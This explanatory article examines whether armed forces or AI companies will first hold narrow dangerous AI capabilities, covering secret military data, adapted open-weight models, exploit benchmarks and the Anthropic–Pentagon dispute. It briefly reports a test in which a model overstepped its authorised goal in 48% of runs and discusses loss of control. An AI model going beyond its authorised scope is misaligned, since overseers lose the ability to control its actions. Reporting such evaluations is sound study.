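# Could militaries and intelligence agencies be first to hold narrow dangerous AI capabilities?

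## What a narrow military lead in AI would be

A narrow military lead in artificial intelligence is a period in which an armed force or intelligence agency can use AI to do one kind of task that no one else can yet do, such as finding vehicles in drone video or breaking into a foreign computer network. People who study AI risk disagree about how likely such leads are. Private companies build the strongest general AI models, and governments mostly buy or adapt them. But governments have secret data, sensors, weapons and existing access to foreign networks that companies lack. A state could therefore be the first to have a dangerous capability even if it relies on a company's general AI model.

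"Military" includes intelligence agencies here, because they and the armed forces share the work. In January 2023, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over the imagery side of Project Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI programme. Maven's detections now feed other platforms across the armed forces, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The US Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War. The House of Representatives voted in July to write that name into law as part of a defence bill, according to AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). In October the name still rested on an executive order, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law* (2026).

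### General and narrow capability

General-purpose AI can perform many different tasks. Narrow AI does one task or a few very similar ones, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives playing chess as an example. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In December 2026, the frontier models open to the public come from companies, led by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra series and Google's Gemini 4, and the companies hold stronger models that they have not released. Companies are ahead partly because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by Bengio and colleagues' estimate.

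A narrow capability is skill at one kind of task, regardless of what else the system can do. The ones that matter most to militaries and intelligence agencies include object detection (locating and labelling things such as tanks in images or video), electronic warfare (jamming, deceiving or protecting radar and radio) and signals intelligence (intelligence drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions). They also include cyber operations and influence operations (organised and usually covert efforts to change what a population believes or does).

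*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates narrow from general AI in a grid that rates systems on both generality and performance. The performance levels run from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman" (better than everyone). In 2023 the grid placed the chess engine Stockfish in the superhuman narrow cell and ChatGPT in the lowest cell for general AI. General models perform much better now, but a system's performance still doesn't determine how general it is, or vice versa.

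The grid compares machines with people, so it doesn't measure one actor's lead over another. A detector that misses half the vehicles a trained analyst would spot counts as mediocre on the grid. But its owner still has a lead if the detector can scan every hour of video that a drone fleet records and no rival has anything like it.

Chess is the clearest example of narrow ability developing separately from general ability. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, counts as an early superhuman performance on a single task. Nearly thirty years later, the best general models still lose to specialised engines. Playing strength is usually measured by Elo rating. A player rated *d* points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, so a 400-point gap gives an expected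 score of about 91%.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) tested how much specialised training helps a small model, called QUEEN. The researchers joined a chess network of 240 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a small language model that had little or no chess training. They then taught the pair to answer questions about positions, and over seven rounds trained it on improved versions of its own analysis. QUEEN reached an estimated rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster on the same scale. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 2071, though both are about a thousand times larger. At those ratings QUEEN should score roughly 95% against Gemini and 97% against GPT-5.6 Sol. QUEEN did worse on its explanations' use of chess concepts, for which GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave its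 own explanations 3.61 out of 5 and QUEEN's 2.76. A model's rating of its own work is doubtful evidence, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that QUEEN is weaker on this measure.

Newer general models have not closed the gap. On a hobbyist leaderboard, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, the best general model in mid-November 2026 was a version of Gemini 4 at 2243, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867. A modest chess engine that the site uses for calibration is rated 2357. These ratings are rough. Gemini 4's is based on 13 games, and the site rates GPT-5.6 Sol at 1587, almost 500 points below the estimate from Bhaskar and colleagues. But the strongest engines are so far above all these ratings that errors of this size hardly affect the comparison.

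A narrow system's lead over general models can be large but temporary, though, because the general models are gaining. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, is rated 1334 on the same leaderboard, about 900 points below Gemini 4. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) rated o3 on a low reasoning setting at only about 758, on a different scale, and it was the best model they tested. The Google DeepMind paper describes the same shift across the field, from single-task systems towards flexible, general ones.

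Chess is a favourable case for specialised systems. Its rules are fixed, its games are easy to generate, and Bhaskar and colleagues could use Stockfish to check the moves in every round of training. No equally good checker exists for spotting camouflaged missile launchers. Stockfish is also free for anyone to download, so nobody holds a lead in chess, even though engines outplay general models. For a state to hold a lead, its specialised system must be both better than the general models and out of everyone else's reach.

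### A model and the system around it

An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions, labels or text. A system is one or more models together with the other components that make them useful. In chess, these other components can make a large difference. A chess engine has an evaluator, which scores a position, and a search routine, which looks ahead through possible moves. The opponents that Bhaskar and colleagues used included the same Stockfish program with different search limits. Its rating was 1978 when it could examine 10 positions per move, 2597 with 1,000 positions and 2838 with 3,000.

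The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes a similar shift in AI generally, from gains on individual tasks towards systems that combine models, tools and operating environments. It uses "frontier AI" more broadly than is common, to include the best specialised models, and it leaves out military settings.

A hazardous military system may need five things besides a model.

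| Ingredient | What it means | Who mostly holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain data | Examples from the task itself, such as labelled drone video or recordings of enemy radar | Armed forces and intelligence agencies, with some imagery in the hands of satellite companies |
| Specialised training | The skill and computing power to fit a model to the task | AI companies and defence contractors, and some government and university laboratories |
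| Access to targets | A view of, or a way into, whatever the system is to find, jam or attack | States, through sensors, spies and network intrusions; criminal hackers in the cyber domain |
| Connection to weapons or networks | A path from the model's output to an effect in the world | Armed forces and agencies, often through software that contractors build |
| Legal authority to act | Permission to strike, intercept or break in | States |

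The first two ingredients work together. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data. In-domain training uses the same kind of data that the system will meet in use. When Bhaskar and colleagues skipped the stage that taught their language model to read the expert chess network, the model could not use the network, even though it was still there. The language model's rating after the next stage was 514 instead of 1782. They gave the same rating of 514 to another model that lost all 32 of its games.

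Raw data is also of little use for most such training until people have labelled it. A news item on NGA's page reports that the agency planned to pay industry more than $700 million, probably over several years, to label images for its computer vision models. According to the same item, the world spent about $800 million on data labelling two years earlier. So the state owns the images, but contractors do much of the labelling, and the division between holders is less clear in practice than in the table.

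Weapon integration means connecting an AI system to sensors, command software and weapons so that its output can lead to a strike. A mediocre model with weapon integration can be more dangerous than an excellent model without it. Legal authority matters in a different way. An intelligence agency may break into a foreign ministry's servers on its government's orders, while a company that did the same would commit a crime. Authority lets an organisation build, test and use a dangerous system openly internally, with a budget, although such a system can exist without it, since criminals act without authority.

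### Three meanings of "first"

Suppose a university laboratory builds a model that finds missile launchers under camouflage nets, and it does well on the laboratory's own test pictures. An intelligence agency with years of labelled imagery then gets the idea to work in snow, in haze and with images from several kinds of satellite. Meanwhile, an army at war connects a crude copy to its artillery. The laboratory was first to build such a system, the agency was first to make one work reliably, and the army was first to use one.

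Morris and colleagues favour the sense closest to existence, in which demonstrating that a system can do a task is enough. They don't require deployment because that would bring in legal, social and ethical hurdles that have little to do with the technology. This is sensible for measuring technical progress but less helpful for judging danger, because an army at war faces lower legal hurdles than a company with customers and a demonstration can mislead.

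Bengio and colleagues define a reliable system as one that consistently performs its intended function under the conditions it was designed for. They also describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. One common cause is domain shift, a difference between training data and real conditions that lowers a model's accuracy. Engineers often score an object detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and combines how many objects it finds with how often it is right. A high score on images of a desert in summer is poor evidence of how well the detector will work in a forest in winter.

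As the army in the example shows, a military can use a capability before it is reliable. Much disagreement about military leads comes from not saying what "first" means. People who expect militaries to lead may be thinking of first use, or of reliable work on data that only a state has, while those who expect companies to lead may be thinking of who first builds a model with the ability at all. Both can be right about the same capability. For example, a company could build the first model able to plan a complex network intrusion, and a state could be the first to use it to carry one out.

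### Dangerous capability, misuse, escalation and loss of control

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misuses it, if it fails, or if the system escapes human control. One current example is writing exploits, which are code or methods that take advantage of software flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that a version of the model without its production safeguards scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. On a second test, ExploitGym, the new model succeeded 42.4% of the time, up from 30.3% for the old one. OpenAI worried that the models might have seen some of these older flaws in training, so it built another test from recent ones. Unlike the flaws in ExploitBench, a zero-day is unknown to those who could fix it. An exploit stockpile is a set of working exploits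 that a state keeps secret for its own operations.

The simplest way for such an ability to do harm is misuse, where a person deliberately uses it against a victim. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that criminal groups and attackers linked to states were already using general-purpose AI in their cyber operations. Their glossary defines malicious use as intentionally causing harm, which works for crime but is too broad for war, because all weapons are meant to cause harm. For an armed force, a workable definition is use that breaks the law or exceeds what its government has authorised, such as using a targeting system against civilians.

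A conflict can escalate, meaning grow in violence or scope, without anyone intending it. For example, a detector might label a transport aircraft as a bomber. An air-defence crew with twenty seconds to decide trusts the label and fires, and the other side answers with missiles. The crew would have followed its orders, and the software would have worked as designed, with an ordinary error rate.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily correct or stop. Bengio and colleagues define it more strictly, as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. OpenAI tested for a milder, related problem with an evaluation modelled on an incident involving the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. It measured whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without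 production safeguards, overstepped the authorised goal in 48% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Overstepping in a test is much less serious than escaping human control, since the testers could end the run at any time.

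## The case that militaries will lead in some narrow domains

The case for military leads starts from secret data. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

- Some hazardous tasks depend on data that exists only in classified collections.
- A state can buy or download a general model and adapt it to those tasks.
- Secrecy rules stop the data from flowing the other way, to the companies.
- So on those tasks the state's adapted system will be better than anything a company has.

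*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this view. A foundation model is a large general model that other developers build on. Grogan argues that AI development is splitting permanently into a commercial track and a classified one. Commercial developers train mostly on public text, while intelligence agencies hold imagery, intercepted communications and reports from human sources, which Grogan describes as "decades of collection that no commercial training set can replicate". The agencies also hold planning records that show how adversaries behave and how commanders make decisions.

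Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, connect the two tracks. An agency can copy one onto an air-gapped network, which has no link to the outside, and train it further on secret material. The company that made the model sees neither the data nor the result, and it can't withdraw the model or limit its use. Grogan wrote just after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. A government with its own copy of an open-weight model avoids such disputes.

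Grogan also claims that the classified track will produce the most capable AI systems, a much stronger claim than the argument requires. The evidence is thin. Grogan concedes that the claims about classified AI are "structurally inferred" from who has access to which data and from public reports of military use. The main example is the US campaign in Iran, where the Pentagon's Maven system helped choose targets. But that system used Claude, a commercial model whose weights Anthropic does not release.

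### Data that only states hold

The best-documented case of a state training a language model on secret data is Israeli. Unit 8200, part of Israel's military intelligence, was building a model from about 100 billion words of Arabic, some of them from intercepted Palestinian conversations, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). The officer leading the project said that existing models could handle formal Arabic but not spoken dialects. Few private calls and messages are available online, and one source said, "It doesn't exist in the quantity needed to train such a model." Even a call telling someone to come outside was useful as an example of how people talk.

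The model was meant to answer questions about particular people, and the investigation's sources thought it could lead to more arrests. The investigation could not establish whether the army had deployed the model, and it gives no measure of the model's accuracy. The case is therefore good evidence that a state can have training data that companies lack, but it doesn't show whether the resulting model was better than theirs.

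Unit 8200 also needed more than data. OpenAI refused the unit direct access to its model, and the project made little progress until the war that began in October 2023. Reservists from companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft then brought skills that few people outside those companies had. The Israeli army has since bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service.

US officials also claim an advantage in data. An AI strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026) lists two decades of operational data among America's main advantages and says that "no other military can replicate" it. But this compares the United States with other militaries, not with AI companies. Much of the data must also have come from fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. A model trained on it could perform worse in a war against China's navy, where conditions would be different.

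Militaries also can't always use the data they have. In a January 2026 speech, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, complained that "too much of our data is stranded" in separate programmes and databases (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* (2025) describes a similar problem in China, where some military researchers wrote in 2023 that they had too little material for training models on defence technology intelligence, partly because state secrets were hard to use. In 2024 a state-owned Chinese defence institute applied for a patent on training a military model with intercepted signals, satellite imagery and reports from human sources. The application is evidence of interest, but it doesn't show that anyone has solved the problem.

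### Buying or downloading the general part

The claim that states can adapt other people's models has better support. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) further trained a small open-weight OpenAI model on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. They compared it with GPT-5, then one of the best general models, on four sets of questions covering infantry and related work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. Both models answered each set at three levels of reasoning effort. Of the twelve comparisons, the small model scored higher in three and lower in two, and the other seven showed no statistically significant difference.

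EdgeRunner AI, the company behind the model, calls this parity, but a small test can miss a real difference. The cyber set had only 142 questions. At medium effort, the adapted model's error rate on it was 39% higher than GPT-5's, with a standard error of 56 percentage points, so the true gap could be large in either direction. The general knowledge set is more informative because it has 5,000 questions. The adapted model's error rate on that set was about 5% lower than GPT-5's at medium effort and about 5% higher at low effort.

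That is still impressive for a model that can run on a device with no network connection. However, the training material wasn't classified, so the result shows how cheaply someone can adapt a model, not how much secret data would help. The company also wrote the tests, and they measure how well the model answers questions, not whether it can find a submarine or break into a network.

China's armed forces seem to be taking the same route. Recorded Future judges it very likely that they and Chinese defence companies have adapted models from Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others, for intelligence work. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* describes Chinese interest in smaller models that could run on front-line equipment. One early product was ChatBIT, which Chinese researchers built from a Meta model. They said it performed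 about 90% as well as GPT-4 but did not explain how they tested it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model*. If the figure is right, specialised training did not make up for starting with a weaker model.

*How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes a planning exercise at a US Marine Corps school. Volunteers from Scale AI, a company that works with the Pentagon, adapted a model called Hermes for the exercise and loaded it with military doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence. A later survey, *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025), cites the article as saying that armed forces must develop their own language models, which is a stronger claim than the article makes.

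Jensen, a professor at the school, and Tadross, who managed Scale AI's defence accounts, concluded that officers can't simply "buy" outside expertise and must help programmers understand their work. They also wanted a "high-side twin" of Hermes, a version on a classified network with access to all classified war plans. This is an argument for adapting a model with officers' help and secret files, which doesn't require a military to build one from scratch.

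Johansson and Riihonen conclude that commercial cloud services could already support many military uses with little development work, although they worry about security and lost connections in the field. They also describe retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for relevant documents and adds them to the question before the model answers. A state could use this method to combine secret reports with the newest model it can get, without training the model further. The method suits written reports better than raw radar recordings, which a language model may not be able to interpret.

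The Pentagon expects to get general-purpose AI from outside companies. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, has described bringing in models from companies that "invested hundreds of billions of dollars" in them, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Department of War memorandum calls for the latest models within 30 days of their public release.

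### How far secrecy keeps companies out

Secrecy keeps most intelligence out of ordinary commercial training. Governments give security clearances to individuals after background checks, and Grogan argues that AI companies, with their international staff, are badly placed to meet this requirement. Yet Grogan also notes that Claude was running in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret cloud regions by November 2024. A company's models can therefore run on classified networks even if most of its employees aren't allowed to access them.

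The US government is also trying to share its data more widely. The memorandum lets the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose. In his speech, Hegseth said he wanted industry partners to see more of the data so they could help the military exploit it.

A weaker version of the premise still holds. A company's cleared engineers may work with secret data on a government network, but the company can't use that data in the model it sells to the public. The state would then have capabilities that the company's public products lack, and the company would have helped build them. Some knowledge would still get out. A reservist who returns to a technology company can't bring intercepted communications along, but will remember which training methods worked.

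### A lasting lead or a temporary one

Even if secrecy holds, the argument has a gap. The state's adapted model may be older or smaller than the best general model, so the secret data has to make up for more than that disadvantage. Suppose the data adds *D* points to a model's score on some task. General models gain *r* points a month on the same task without it, and the state's system starts from a model *m* months behind the best one. The state is ahead as long as

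*D* > *r* × *m*.

If the data adds 12 points and general models gain 2 points a month, a state using a four-month-old model is 4 points ahead, while one using an eight-month-old model is 4 points behind. Real progress is less regular, but this example shows why the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days. The delay is also longer than public release dates suggest, because companies have unreleased models. Using open-weight models adds further delay. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model in December 2026 was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American one was about six months behind.

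A state can keep its lead as general models improve, because it can adapt the better models too. The lead ends when a new general model has already learned the same thing from public sources, so the state's secret data adds little.

Grogan holds the version of the view in which that never happens and the lead lasts. This is most plausible where the data records facts that nobody could work out from public information. For example, a rival may keep some radar signals in reserve for wartime, and a model can't work out what they look like through general reasoning. Electronic warfare is therefore a plausible area for a lasting lead. But the rival can change its radar, and old recordings then lose much of their value. A lasting lead therefore needs continuing access to the target, and last month's recordings may matter more than "decades of collection".

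In the temporary version, the state is ahead only until general models catch up. This fits tasks where public data resembles secret data. Lorries, for example, look much the same in military and civilian drone videos. The Israeli case may also belong here. The complaint about spoken Arabic concerned the models of a few years ago, and a general model could learn a dialect from podcasts and television, without intercepted calls. Those sources still wouldn't reveal what two particular people had said to each other, so the state's advantage in surveillance could outlast its advantage in language.

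A temporary lead can still be dangerous. Six months is long enough to fight a war or break into a great many networks.

### Where other views disagree, and what to look for

People who expect AI companies to lead in these domains too mostly deny that secret data is decisive. They think general ability, or public and synthetic data, can replace it. They can also argue that states don't get the best models to adapt, because the companies keep those to themselves.

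Others think the danger comes from combining a company's model with a state's data, access and weapons. They reject the idea that secrecy keeps companies and states apart, so they doubt that a lead belongs to the state alone. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), from the US National Defense University, comes close to this view when it predicts that future competition will depend on "interconnected ecosystems" of defence, industry, finance and data. People who worry most about commanders trusting weak systems too much can accept the whole argument, but they deny that a system has to be ahead of others to be dangerous.

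If this view is right, an agency's adapted model should beat the newest general model on the agency's own tests, and should do so again after each new release. Those scores will usually be secret, and states have hidden leads in cryptography for years, so a lack of published results is only weak evidence against the view. Spending is easier to see. If secret data is as valuable as this view implies, agencies should keep paying to label it and retrain models on it even as general models improve.

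They should also find it hard to change suppliers, because each new model would need the same specialised training again. In September 2026 the Pentagon expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, about seven months after the dispute came to a head (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The speed suggests that most of this work had relied on general ability, which another supplier could provide. But the Pentagon was only beginning to deploy frontier models tuned for military use, so a later switch would be a stronger test. If an agency with years of secret data on a task dropped its own specialised model for a standard commercial one, that would count heavily against a lasting lead.

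## The case that AI companies lead here too

People who expect AI companies to lead even in military and intelligence work point to the speed of general progress. A new frontier model usually improves at many skills at once, while a state's specialised project improves one. Breaking into a network, for instance, requires reading code, planning many steps ahead and recovering from mistakes, which companies already train their models to do for customers who want software written. A more capable model may also need fewer examples to learn a new task, which would make a large archive of secret data less valuable.

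Delay makes things worse for the state. In the previous section's example, secret data added 12 points to a model's score, and general models gained 2 points a month. Suppose a company has its newest model for three months before release, and an agency then takes four months to clear and adapt it. General models gain 14 points in those seven months, so the agency is 2 points behind the company despite its secret data.

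Hacking provides the best evidence for this view. Intelligence agencies have broken into foreign networks for decades, but the model that caused alarm in 2026, Mythos, came from Anthropic. The company withheld the first version from the public because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. OpenAI and others have since introduced models with similar abilities. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

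Officials seem to have learned about Mythos from its maker, Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes David Sacks, who co-leads a council that advises President Trump on technology, as saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". This is Sacks's description of what Amodei said. An agency could also have developed a similar capability earlier, and officials who knew about it would have had reason not to mention it.

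### Governments as customers

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the main US agency for signals intelligence, and it also breaks into foreign networks. In August 2026 its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and would use it. Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or getting a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba didn't say which models the agency uses or whether any company had given it an unreleased one.

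US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence force, takes a similar approach. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, wants the strongest models from any vendor or country, even China. The command is building infrastructure to let its operators switch between models. It got its first dedicated AI funding in 2026 and is spending some of it on trials of commercial AI. An organisation with a long-standing lead in AI would probably have had dedicated funding sooner, although earlier work could have drawn on other budgets.

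In a directive of 5 June 2026, the White House came close to admitting that the state is behind. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives agencies 120 days to revise their buying rules so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. Its stated aim is to close the "capability gap" between the AI available to the public and the AI that national security staff have. According to Government Executive (2026), the directive reflects a growing view in the White House that security agencies adopt frontier AI too slowly.

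One US official described that gap to Vincent in September, saying that 20 minutes of work with a personal Claude subscription at home would take four hours on government systems. This is one anonymous person's rough estimate, and the complaint was mostly about missing features. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff, the official couldn't build agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves), connect other software to the models or use them in an email inbox. Better software around the same models might close much of the gap. The comparison is good evidence of slow adoption but has little bearing on what a specialist analyst can do on a classified network.

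Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", because that model's maker might have fallen behind. His remedy was "to get multiple models", which means buying from more companies. The Pentagon would have had less to worry about if it had a comparable model of its own.

### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

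Anthropic was the single supplier. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security users, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. By January 2026 its terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations.

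The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. In a March 2026 memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. Michael said the company had wanted an "approval role" in operations, and later explained that he meant Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to the two bans if the Pentagon called in real time.

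Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier. He also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use of Claude in the operation that Michael later cited.

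On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

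Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process, but said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The court also found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

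The other court, the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, sided with the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model might be unpredictable, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas's opinion held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

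The ruling left Anthropic shut out of military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it.

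The Pentagon switched suppliers without waiting for the courts. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that by 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers, and that it had moved the Maven work months earlier. He said people using Maven liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok faster than both, though he had an interest in presenting the move as a success. The replacements he named also came from companies, so the Pentagon still depended on the industry, though no longer on one supplier.

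### Early access to company models

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on testing frontier models for hacking ability. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cyber defence agency 60 days to develop classified tests and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

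The rest of the process is voluntary. A company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Defense One reports that the White House has told developers the programme excludes open-weight models.

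Outsiders know little about how this works. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It planned to give the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the framework a "de facto" licensing system.

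Even before the framework existed, the government had shown it could delay a release. In June, Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a government directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. O'Brien reported that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved that same month. OpenAI released the model to the public in July.

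Early access reduces the state's delay. In the example above, getting the model a month sooner would let the agency have it as early as the company does. If the agency could also try the model against foreign networks it had already entered, it might be the first to use a new hacking ability, even though a company built the model. Its head start over the public could exceed 30 days, because the trusted partners may get the model before everyone else. However, the order allows limits on how the government uses a model during this period. An agency that can only run tests will learn what the model can do but can't yet use it in operations.

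The government's early access to models also shows that the capability began at the companies. The NSA's director can only assess a model that a company has already built and chosen to submit, so the company's staff will have used it first. The government can also disrupt its own access to models. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Defense One later attributed the loss to a dispute over export controls and said the government had since lifted the restrictions.

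### What buying general models leaves open

The best counterargument is that a state may buy general models and still have better classified systems for narrow tasks, just as an air force may buy its office software from Microsoft and still have the best radar in the world.

Probability makes the point more exact. Let *L* mean that an agency has a secret system that beats every company's model at some narrow task, and let *B* mean that the agency buys general models. Learning *B* multiplies the odds of *L* by

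P(*B* given *L*) / P(*B* given not *L*).

An agency would want general models for translation, programming and paperwork whether or not it had the secret system. Both probabilities are therefore close to 1, and so is their ratio, so *B* hardly changes the odds.

The ratio is lower when an agency buys a model for a task in which it might have a lead. For example, the NSA is using versions of Mythos experimentally to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. An agency with strong tools of its own might still want another one, so this counts only somewhat against a large AI lead in hacking, and it isn't evidence about radar.

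Some of the officials and documents that show agencies depend on AI companies also leave open the possibility that agencies have secret systems of their own. Kosiba said that the NSA had used AI for decades. Novotny wants Cyber Command to be able to run "something very boutique" if its operators need it. The June directive lets agencies develop AI internally when security or the mission rules out a commercial product, and it calls for a classified annex. It also orders agencies to share data and models for common national security tasks. None of this shows that a government system has outperformed a company's model. Much of the NSA's older AI may have been simple by current standards, and an agency might build its own system because it is easier to secure, even if it performs worse.

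The case for companies is strongest in work based on text and computer code, because general models learn from enormous amounts of both. It's weaker where the data comes from sensors that companies don't have, such as military radar receivers. General models have improved greatly at chess without matching specialised engines, so fast progress doesn't guarantee that they will soon overtake the best narrow system.

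## Two further views: the danger lies in the combination, or in weak systems that are trusted

Some people think that whether states or companies will be ahead is the wrong question. On the combination view, neither has the most dangerous capabilities alone, because these appear only when a company's model is combined with a state's data, access and authority. On the over-trust view, military AI is dangerous because commanders rely on it even though it is unreliable, so it can do great harm without being more advanced than other AI.

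### Capabilities that neither side has alone

On the combination view, the danger comes from joining what companies have with what states have. Companies have the strongest models and much of the training skill, while states have most of the domain data, access to targets, weapons and legal authority. A model that can plan a bombing campaign can't carry one out without current intelligence and aircraft, and an archive of drone video doesn't help a military find targets if nobody has time to watch it.

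If a system needs both a company's model and something a military or intelligence agency supplies, each side could claim credit for the whole capability, because the system would fail without its part. Asking which side had the capability first then makes little sense. The date that matters is when someone connected the two parts, which could be long after the company released the model.

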